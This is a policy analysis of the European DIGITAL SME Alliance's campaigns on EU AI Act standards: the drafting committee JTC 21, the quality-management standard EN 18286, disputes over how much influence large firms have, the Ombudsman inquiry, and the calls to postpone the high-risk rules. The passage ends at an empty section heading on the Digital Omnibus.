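# The European DIGITAL SME Alliance and the standards for the EU AI Act

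## The Alliance, the committee and the legal role of AI standards

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance (DIGITAL SME, or "the Alliance") is a Brussels association that lobbies for Europe's small and medium-sized technology firms. EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as one with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover or balance sheet below set limits. Since 2021 the Alliance has campaigned on the technical standards that support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It argues that large companies write most of these standards, that small firms cannot afford to use them, and that the standards are arriving too late. It has asked for a place on the committee that drafts them, free access to the finished texts, and a postponement of the Act's rules on high-risk systems until the standards exist.

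The dispute over the standards matters because the AI Act states only in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves most of the detail to them. Private committees, rather than legislators, draft the standards, and a firm that follows the right one gets a legal advantage over a firm that does not.

### Whom the Alliance represents

Most of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's members are associations, and it counts firms through them. It reports 30 national and regional associations and more than 45,000 companies. The full members listed in its *Members & Partners* include BITMi, the German federation of mid-sized IT companies; CONETIC, BITMi's Spanish counterpart; CNA, an Italian confederation of craft businesses and small firms in general; and Skillnet Ireland, a national agency.

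The headline number warrants some caution. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, an undated profile on an EU website, lists the same 30 associations but only around 20,000 firms. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Become a Member* lists 600,000 employees and yearly revenues of 5 billion, without giving a currency. That is roughly 8,300 per employee, too little to pay the staff of a software company, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong. As in any federation, a firm counts as represented if its national association is a member, whether or not the firm has a view on AI standards.

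Secretary General Sebastiano Toffaletti speaks for the Alliance in public. The organisation is small. Signumi's company-data profile, *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, lists the equivalent of 20 full-time staff in 2024, up from about 12 in 2022, and a loss of about €83,000 for 2024. The Alliance takes part in EU-funded projects and asks for donations in its *SUPPORT DIGITAL SME*. The Signumi profile does not break down income by source, so it is unclear how much the Alliance depends on project money from the institutions it lobbies.

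The Alliance has its strongest influence on standard-setting through a second organisation, Small Business Standards (SBS). Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, provides for publicly supported bodies to represent interests that have little influence in technical committees, and SBS has the mandate to represent SMEs. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *SME Representation*, the Alliance is a founding member of SBS and is responsible for its work on information and communication technology. SBS has 22 member associations and 75 experts in 290 technical bodies, and is co-financed by the EU and EFTA, the free-trade group that includes Norway and Switzerland, according to its *SBS Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Alliance represents SBS at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and the two organisations share a Brussels street address. Because of these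 ties, they are not two independent voices when they take the same position on an AI standard.

### From a legal requirement to a usable standard

The AI Act follows the method of EU product safety law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes how legislation sets the goals that a product must meet and harmonised standards define how to meet them. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of three recognised organisations writes at the European Commission's request. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, handle the standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies.

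In May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record keeping, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. These subjects follow the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of 30 April 2025, which affected the Act's own timetable.

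JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC established in June 2021, drafts the standards. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs its secretariat. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the secretariat, describes the participants as large and small businesses, researchers, consumer representatives and campaign groups from more than 20 countries, who have to agree on the content. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out where a draft departs from the Act, but they do not write the text.

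European committees are supposed to use international standards where they can. For quality management, the existing candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI. The Commission judged that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's, so it asked for a new standard. That standard, EN 18286, is the first to have gone through the whole process.

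Once JTC 21 has a mature draft, the draft goes to the national standards bodies. Each body runs a public consultation and submits comments that should reflect a national consensus. The bodies then vote. EN 18286 reached this stage in October 2025, according to Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. In the same month, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" to save time. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, one measure allows a draft that passes this vote to go directly to publication, without the separate final vote that could otherwise follow.

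CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Adoption alone gave firms no legal benefit. The Commission first has to assess whether the text accurately reflects the law, and Gornet and Maxwell note that it can send a draft back for changes. They also report that the legal scholar Martin Ebers thinks the Commission lacks the staff and technical means for a comprehensive check. If the assessment is positive, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a step known as citation. EN 18286 was cited on 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. A week later it was still the only standard cited for the Act, according to the European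 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026.

Citation creates a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a system built to the cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. An annex maps the standard's clauses to the provisions of the Act, so a firm can see which obligations it has dealt with. Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission may write its own technical requirements, called common specifications.

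### Votes, comments and money

Only the national standards bodies vote, so a company that wants to influence a vote has to join its national body, usually for a fee, and argue its case in the national committee that follows JTC 21. Its expert can then ask to join a European working group, which drafts the text of the standards. Taking part is valuable even without a vote, because a committee that works by consensus settles a good deal before voting.

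Other participants can comment but not vote. SBS has a right to issue opinions on CEN and CENELEC texts. Liaison organisations, which have included the Alliance since July 2023, attend the committee's meetings and see its working documents. The Commission has no vote either, but its control over citation gives it something close to a veto. Gornet and Maxwell point out that neither the European Parliament nor the member states have a veto. The openness of the process is still in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, called on the Commission to improve transparency around the work.

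Gornet and Maxwell write that the expert's institution covers the membership fee. It normally also pays the expert's salary for days spent in meetings. A multinational can assign someone to standards work full time, but in a firm of ten, the person who understands the product well enough to comment on a draft is probably also building it.

Public money fills part of the gap. SBS appoints experts to speak for small firms, and its annual report mentions a revised "lump-sum system" for these experts. The EU also funds StandICT.eu, a fellowship programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts, or about €7,800 each. That might cover a few weeks of a specialist's time, but drafting takes years. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* names one fellow, Christian Grafenauer, as convenor for EN 18286, an influential role. The Commission gives separate grants to the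 standards organisations, partly to hire experts where a committee lacks technical knowledge or a range of voices. EISMEA's *Support to Standardisation activities performed by CEN, CENELEC and ETSI* (2025), a call from the EU agency that handles such grants, was open only to those three organisations.

### A ten-person firm with CV-screening software

A hypothetical company with ten employees sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for an employer. It first has to find out which of the Act's rules apply to it. SBS and the Alliance, with the innovation network EIT Digital, offer an online questionnaire that sorts AI systems into four risk levels. This product is clearly high-risk, because the European Commission's *AI Act* gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use.

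Since the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026, the requirements for such a firm apply from 2 December 2027. Before it sells its software, the firm must have a risk management system, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the employer, a way for a human to oversee the rankings, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for testing the product, managing data, monitoring the software after sale and reporting serious incidents. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark.

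In December 2026 the firm has a cited standard for only one of these tasks, quality management. It can buy EN 18286 (the price is the subject of the Alliance's third campaign), set up the procedures it requires and keep records to show that people follow them. The annex shows which parts of the Act this covers. If an inspector doubts that the firm's quality management meets the legal requirement, the inspector has to show that it doesn't. This is still a lot of work for ten people, but they know what they have to do and when they have done enough.

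Compliance is harder for training data because no cited standard covers it yet. The Act requires the firm to examine its data for possible bias but does not specify which measure of bias to use. If the software shortlists men and women at the same rate but wrongly rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, it meets one common definition of fairness and fails another. Gornet and Maxwell stress that many such definitions cannot be met at the same time. The firm therefore has to choose a measure, run the tests, document why the result satisfies the law, and defend that reasoning if an authority disagrees. It may well have to pay a lawyer or consultant, and it will not know whether its answer was good enough until somebody challenges it.

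A cited standard on data and bias would help with much of this, though perhaps less than the firm hopes. It could supply common definitions and test methods. Gornet and Maxwell argue that a standard should not specify which definition of fairness suits a given use, or how much unfairness is tolerable, because those are questions for regulators and judges. If the drafters follow that advice, the ten people who built the CV software will still have to make the hardest decision about it themselves.

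For some high-risk systems, notably biometric ones, a provider can avoid an audit by an outside body if it applies harmonised standards in full. This benefit doesn't extend to recruitment software, because Article 43 of the Act lets its providers assess themselves whether or not they apply the standards. The CV firm still gains certainty and a better position in a dispute from applying a standard.

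### Why a voluntary standard is hard to refuse

The firm may still ignore EN 18286. Regulation 1025/2012 defines standards as voluntary, and a provider may show by other means that it complies. Lawyers have doubted for years that this freedom means much in practice. Laila Medina, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, addressed the question in a 2023 opinion in a case about public access to standards. As Gornet and Maxwell report, she reasoned that a manufacturer that doesn't follow the harmonised standard must prove its own compliance, a commercial risk that none would take. She also saw no realistic alternative, because nobody else has a financial reason to write competing standards. In 2016, the Court held in *James Elliott*, a dispute over building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

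These arguments come from product law and cases about ordinary physical goods. Nobody can yet say how AI companies will behave, because the high-risk obligations do not apply until the end of 2027 and most of the standards are unfinished. Some large providers may decide that their own methods are better and that they can defend them, since they have compliance departments and can spread the cost of a legal argument over millions of users.

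The CV firm has neither. Its customers are employers, many of them larger than it is, and an employer's legal department will find it easier to accept a supplier that works to EN 18286 than to read the supplier's own justification. If a competitor can point to the standard and the firm cannot, the firm could lose the contract long before any inspector investigates. It therefore depends heavily on a text it had little chance to influence, and the Alliance built its first campaign on this dependence.

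## The campaign for a place in the drafting committee

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance objected to the role of standards in the AI Act soon after the Commission proposed the law in April 2021. For two years it argued that small firms needed a larger part in writing the standards, and in July 2023 it gained a seat in JTC 21. Many others share its belief that large companies dominate the drafting. Some evidence supports this belief, but less than one might expect.

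### From position paper to seat

The Alliance published a position paper on the proposed Act in autumn 2021. The European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *European AI Act, position paper issued by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance* lists seven contributing experts, including Emilia Tantar, who has "CEN and CENELEC" after her name. So the Alliance seems to have had a link to the standards organisations well before it had a seat on the drafting committee.

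According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *European AI Act*, a summary of the paper, AI was still at an early stage of development. Complex rules and a shift of decisions from the market to technical committees could push out small firms' products. Larger companies dominated those committees, so many standards were impractical for small firms, which would have to take time away from their products to deal with them.

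These two arguments are in tension, because if AI is too young for detailed standards, a committee full of small firms would also be writing them too early. In its later requests, the Alliance assumed that the standards would be written and asked for a bigger part in the work. The summary also overstated one burden by stating that high-risk products would need an assessment "with a public body". *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that most providers can do the assessment in-house.

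In its 2022 paper *AI Standardisation Requests*, the Alliance commented on the Commission's draft request to the standards organisations. It asked that the organisations report on what conformity assessment costs SMEs and on how far SMEs take part at national and EU level. It also wanted them to consult an SBS working group and the Alliance's own AI focus group on drafts, to reach firms that don't belong to a standards body. It warned against prohibitively expensive tests, such as those that need very large datasets.

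In *AI Standardisation Request*, a companion text, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance backed an "inclusiveness fund" to bring more SME experts into technical committees, an idea from a CEN-CENELEC ad hoc group. Part of the text evidently came from SBS, because it contains the words "SBS would therefore like to stress". The Alliance also urged drafters to reuse existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 25012 on data quality, instead of writing new ones. That might spare small firms many overlapping documents, but it would also bring in texts from international committees, where large companies are even stronger than in JTC 21, according to people whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed.

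The Alliance then addressed an open letter to the European Parliament, which 60 companies and business associations signed, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*. That is a modest number for a federation of this size, although some signatories were associations with their own members. Only one of the letter's seven demands, the active inclusion of SMEs in standard-setting, concerned standards. The others included fines adapted to a firm's size and compulsory "sandboxes", supervised schemes in which firms can test new products.

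### What the seat allows

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance may attend JTC 21's meetings, read its working documents, propose technical documents that could become CEN or CENELEC publications, and introduce preparatory work, but it cannot vote. The Alliance's *DIGITAL SME signs a liaison agreement with CEN-CENELEC’s JTC21 on Artificial Intelligence* sets out these terms and adds that the Alliance will work against a "one-size-fits-all" approach.

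Small firms already had a representative on the committee, SBS. It can join any CEN or CENELEC technical body without applying, and its experts have equal rights in the working groups, according to *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report by the environmental coalition ECOS to which the Alliance contributed. Access is harder at the international level. An organisation that wants liaison status has to apply separately to each committee of ISO or IEC, the two main international standards bodies, and the committee votes on the application. Access to these committees matters in Europe too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that in late 2024 more than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list closely resembled ISO or IEC texts.

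Confidentiality limits what the Alliance can do with its seat. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in CEN and CENELEC's work. The Alliance has invited its members to send in points for discussion, but on a strict reading of this rule it could not show them the draft. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), firms can see a draft at the public enquiry, where anyone from a member country may comment without joining a national standards body. By then the drafters have settled much of the text.

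### What came of the requests

No public record shows that the Alliance or its experts contributed to a draft, but the confidentiality rules may have kept any contributions private.

SBS convenes JTC 21's Working Group 2, which handles the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A convenor leads the discussion and has a large say in when the group has reached consensus. SBS, the official representative of small firms, therefore runs the group responsible for EN 18286, the only standard cited so far. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies have shut small firms out, though small firms may still have too few experts in the group.

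The Alliance got part of what it asked for in 2022. The Commission's final request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped SMEs take part. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on the participants' backgrounds, so these reports evidently lack a usable head count. No report on the cost of conformity assessment for SMEs is public, nor is any record of regular consultations with the Alliance's focus group.

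No inclusiveness fund seems to exist under that name. But the Commission has paid for projects that help SMEs and civil society participate, and it gives SBS an average of €1.65 million a year for standards work of all kinds. JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which SBS and ETUC initiated in January 2023, six months before the Alliance was admitted. ETUC has chaired it from the start. It is unclear how much of this the Alliance can take credit for, since SBS and the trade unions were also pressing for wider participation.

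### Who sits in JTC 21

The Alliance's complaint about dominance holds only if large firms supply most of the experts, the experts shape the text, and the resulting text costs small firms more.

The best-known evidence on the first point is Corporate Europe Observatory's count from January 2025. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, so the group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It then added people whom others had described as members and a few found through conference profiles and similar sources. It identified 143 people, of whom 54 represented corporations, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society. Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. The count included four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon.

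Euronews (2025) reported these figures as if the 143 were the whole committee. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The group sees no reason to assume that some groups report their membership more than others, but consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a commercial reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn that civil servants don't have.

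A bigger problem for the Alliance is that the count does not separate large firms from small ones. Nearly a quarter of the 54 corporate representatives, about 13 people, came from US corporations. Together with Huawei's four, they make up about 12% of the sample. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, but the report does not show how many of these were small. It also puts a one-person consultancy in the same category as Deloitte. An expert from a small software firm presumably counts as industry, so if the Alliance brought more such experts into the committee, the industry share that Corporate Europe Observatory complains about would rise.

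In March 2025 the inclusiveness task group sent a questionnaire to JTC 21's experts, and this second count gave the opposite result. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Two months earlier, the Commission had conceded to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. The committee probably didn't change that fast. The difference may be due to how consultants described themselves. If all 24 in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, 62% of that sample would have fallen outside industry. The Commission gives no response rate, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login.

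The membership list of at least one national committee gives a better idea of company size. At BSI, the British standards body, which still takes part in European standardisation, over half of the 89 members come from industry, but only a quarter are large corporations or multinationals. If other countries are similar, large firms do not supply most of the experts.

Mélanie Gornet, who co-wrote Gornet and Maxwell, supports a weaker claim in her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet 2025). She concludes that large multinationals are over-represented in the European standards organisations and have significant influence there. This is easier to defend, because the European DIGITAL SME Alliance often points out that SMEs are 99% of EU businesses, and although they may be far less than 99% of the firms building high-risk AI, nobody suggests that they have anything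 close to that share of the seats.

### Who shapes the draft

The time experts can spend on the work probably matters more than the number of experts. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams because they have the resources. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money. She does not draw the same conclusion about small firms, but a company of ten would probably find it no easier.

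Companies that already have internal rules for AI have another advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A start-up may have nothing to submit, but a large company can submit its own policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

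Only national delegations vote on the result, and the head of a delegation must present the national committee's agreed position. This is a real check, but a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations. Much of this testimony is anonymous, and outsiders cannot verify it because the minutes are not public.

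The dispute over using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, for quality management is a better test of corporate influence. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor for the corresponding work in JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it. The Commission rejected it, objecting that it deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, but the dispute delayed the start of the work by over a year.

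Large firms could therefore set the starting point and cause delays, but they could not dictate the outcome when the Commission opposed them. They may have more influence over the points that small firms care about most, such as how much paperwork a procedure requires, because the Commission has no strong view on them.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC made regular attendance even more important by asking JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. CEN and CENELEC made the decision in consultation with SBS and the other organisations that represent under-represented interests, and described it as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. The choice was understandable given how late the standards were, but a small firm that had been unable to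 afford regular attendance was unlikely to qualify for the group. Unless one of its experts is in the group, the Alliance's seat gives it little more than a late chance to comment on these six drafts.

### What it costs a small firm

The claim that large firms' influence makes standards more expensive for small firms has the least evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory complains that corporate influence makes the rules too weak. Its sources say that large technology companies want light standards, and Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Lighter standards should be cheaper for everyone, but the Alliance complains that corporate influence makes the rules too burdensome.

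Both can be right if a light standard is also vague. Gornet argues that the standards organisations avoid hard choices by keeping their texts general, leaving them too vague to turn principles into practical compliance measures. Large companies can fill the gaps more easily than small ones. If this is the main problem, the Alliance should be asking for more detailed standards, which is hard to reconcile with its complaints about complexity.

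Small firms would face some of the disadvantage whoever wrote the standards, because even standards written entirely by small firms would take staff time to apply. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists an imbalance of participation and influence among the problems with the standards. But its estimate that compliance will cost SMEs at least about €200,000 a year does not separate the effect of that imbalance from the fixed cost of documentation and testing. The cost reports that the Alliance requested in 2022 might have helped separate the two.

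### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, rather than the Alliance, complained about the issue to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry that September.

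In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards organisations produced them. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, it still denied responsibility for the technical content but accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring". Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and it had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It said it could not publish the experts' affiliations because it didn't have them, as the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

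The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. That is a good reason to include engineers from companies, but it doesn't settle how many should come from multinationals and how many from small firms. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This objection is more awkward for the Alliance, because the rule would exclude its own members.

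In a letter of 30 April 2026, published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness. She was not yet satisfied on transparency, particularly public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership. She noted that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on documents from the drafting process.

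In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21. Because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, the Ombudsman can scrutinise them only through the Commission.

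## The campaign to postpone the high-risk rules until standards exist

By autumn 2025 the lack of finished standards had become a more urgent complaint for the Alliance than its place on the committee. The high-risk obligations were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and JTC 21 had not finished any of the standards written for them. The Alliance asked the EU to postpone the obligations. The EU did so in July 2026, but it set fixed dates instead of the flexible condition the Alliance wanted. Large companies had asked for a postponement before the Alliance's report appeared, so it is hard to tell how much difference the Alliance made.

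### Fifteen of forty-five

The Alliance published a report on the Act's readiness on 22 October 2025. It found that most standards were still drafts, many member states had not named enforcement bodies, and test environments were lacking, according to MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025). In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, Toffaletti (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had published 15 of 45 standards, the Commission had cited none, and nearly half would not be ready by August 2026 even on optimistic projections. Toffaletti also reported that only eight of the 27 member states had clearly designated authorities to supervise the market. In May 2025 only Spain had a regulatory sandbox ready, and ten countries had not even proposed a law to create one.

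Toffaletti does not explain the figure of 45, but it is close to the size of JTC 21's whole work programme. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), the full study behind the cost estimate of €200,000 a year, counted 10 published standards and 33 in development in February 2025. About 35 of these served the Commission's request. The rest cover other subjects, such as the environmental sustainability of AI. The Alliance was therefore wrong to describe 45 standards as "mandated by the AI Act" in a joint letter.

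The figure of 15 is also misleading, but it makes the situation look better than it was. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, published in July 2026, as the first standard in support of the Act, so none of the 15 can have been a harmonised standard for it. For legal purposes, the count in October 2025 was therefore zero out of about 35. Some of the 15 were technical reports, which set no requirements. Others came from ISO and IEC, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, whose definition of risk does not match the Act's. A firm could have learned something about AI governance from the 15, but they would have given it no presumption of conformity. A standard must also be cited after it is published, which took another three months for EN 18286.

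However, no firm needs all 35. The secretariat's slides for the Council of the EU list five foundational standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Other standards supplement these, and some of them deal with computer vision, which is irrelevant to a firm that ranks written job applications. Kilian and colleagues also report that the Commission criticised the number of standards in an unpublished assessment in February 2025.

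### Why the standards were late

The original timetable was unrealistic. The median time from a request to a finished standard is 28.5 months, according to CEN figures that Kilian and colleagues cite. The Commission allowed 23 months for standards on ten subjects, in a field with no harmonised standards to build on. EN 18286 took nearly 38 months.

The Council of the EU slides list several reasons for the delay. The standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. That last reason is awkward for the Alliance because the small-firm experts it wants to bring in would often be newcomers too. Bisconti (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, points to the technology itself. An AI system can behave unpredictably and may change over its lifetime, its performance depends on its data,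 and methods for evaluating it are immature, so it is difficult to write a test that a system either passes or fails. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 had also delayed the quality management work by more than a year.

In 2025 the Commission moved the deadline for the standards to August 2026, the month the obligations were due to begin. Firms would have had no time to use the standards even if they arrived on time. In its early 2025 programme, JTC 21 expected a vote on the bias standard in June 2026 and one on risk management at the end of September 2026, after the obligations would have started. The Alliance's warning was correct, but anyone following the committee's public schedule could have given it months earlier.

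### Two versions of the demand

In the op-ed, Toffaletti asked for a delay only for SMEs, with enforcement against them starting no earlier than six months after all relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were operational. The August 2026 date would presumably still have applied to larger companies.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, went further and called on the Commission to delay enforcement until August 2027 or six months after the same tools were ready, whichever came later. The letter mentioned "particular consideration for SMEs" but did not limit the delay to them or specify any extra relief.

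Neither version has a final date. Both also depend on which standards are "relevant", a word the Alliance does not define. If only the five foundational standards count, the six months could start fairly soon. If all 45 count, one stalled document on computer vision could delay the rules for recruitment software. Somebody would have to decide when the condition was met, and a company that disagreed might well go to court.

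### What waiting costs a small firm

The Alliance argues that large technology companies can cope with legal uncertainty because they have compliance teams and legal budgets. Without a standard, a small firm has to either guess what the law requires and risk expensive rework, or hold back its product. This is plausible, since the CV-screening firm described earlier would have had to choose a measure of bias by August 2026 and might then have found that the eventual standard specified a different one.

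Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations with 5 to about 4,000 employees, including the AI model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Most thought the August 2026 date impractical and estimated that a single standard typically takes 12 months to implement, even with outside help. Early-stage start-ups struggled to plan because they lacked clear timelines and detailed guidance, whereas growth-phase start-ups had begun preparing in mid-2023. One manufacturer could document how it developed its systems but did not know which methods of validating their performance would be acceptable.

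AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. The study describes this as a significant burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. A medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology firms expected costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

These are forecasts from a small sample of companies with an interest in looser deadlines. The researchers have interests as well. Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and runs CertifAI, a firm that sells AI testing. Dominik Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Linda Jäck works for the policy institute of the investor General Catalyst. Most of the costs come from complying with the Act, and a delay would postpone these but not remove them. Late standards add only the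 cost of the rework and the legal advice, which nobody has measured separately.

The interviews support the claim that small firms have a harder time, but experience of regulation seemed to matter as well as size. Companies already subject to medical device law were more confident than companies in previously unregulated fields, although start-ups and smaller SMEs struggled even in healthcare.

The study gives less support to the Alliance's figure of six months. Toffaletti writes that companies need this long to review the standards, test their systems and make changes, but he cites no evidence. If one standard takes 12 months, six months for several is far too short. In their shorter summary, Kilian and colleagues give 6–12 months for one standard, which makes the Alliance's figure the most optimistic estimate available.

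### The case against waiting

Consumer and digital rights groups had rejected a postponement before the Alliance asked for one. According to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, 43 associations wrote to ask three commissioners on 9 July 2025 not to delay or reopen the Act. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups and BEUC is the European consumer organisation. The associations were especially worried about a "stop the clock" mechanism.

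Their main objection is that postponement leaves people, such as job applicants, without the protection of the high-risk rules for longer. Data protection and discrimination law apply regardless, but until the high-risk rules start, the maker of CV-screening software has no duty under the Act to examine its training data for bias or to make human oversight possible. Applicants whom the software wrongly rejects before then gain nothing when the rules take effect.

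The delay may permanently exempt some high-risk systems. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the start date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes clear that one unit sold in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. Each month of delay therefore adds systems to the exempt group. Many will eventually lose the exemption because providers update software often, but there will be disputes about which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

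A start date that depends on the standards also gives the people who draft them a reason not to hurry. Companies that would rather avoid the obligations have experts in JTC 21, and a committee that works by consensus is easy to slow down. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. But ordinary disagreements, such as the one over ISO/IEC 42001, also take time, and under the Alliance's formula each could have postponed the obligations.

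A last possible date would have reduced this problem, as would common specifications, the Commission's fallback, but the Alliance called for neither in its op-ed or letter. Kilian and colleagues explain that the Commission can use common specifications only if the standards organisations miss their deadline or are bound to miss it. By extending the deadline to August 2026, the Commission therefore made its fallback harder to use.

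### Whether a general delay helps large companies

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens, Philips and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. According to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, they wanted time for implementation and for "further simplification of the new rules". The law firm Pinsent Masons names Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz as supporters of a similar appeal. In March 2026 DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter*, from a group of industry associations, pressed for a separate law to postpone the deadlines quickly.

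Toffaletti had urged the EU to resist "pressure from powerful incumbents", yet the joint letter asked for something powerful incumbents also wanted. The request could still make sense for small firms. If large suppliers had been ready in August 2026 and small ones had not, cautious customers would have bought from the large ones. Delaying the rules for everybody prevents that, and small firms may gain more from the delay because they were further behind.

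The exemption for existing systems, by contrast, puts start-ups at a disadvantage. A company can keep selling an established product unchanged after the start date, while a start-up that launches a rival product in 2028 must comply from the first day. Large companies probably have more products that qualify for the exemption.

The op-ed's narrower demand fits the Alliance's argument better because it would have given extra time only to small firms. But it is harder to defend to the public, since a ten-person firm's software can reject as many job applicants as a multinational's, and the supplier's size makes no difference to those applicants. Small firms might not have liked the result either, because an employer's lawyers could have preferred a supplier already bound by the rules.

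### The Digital Omnibus

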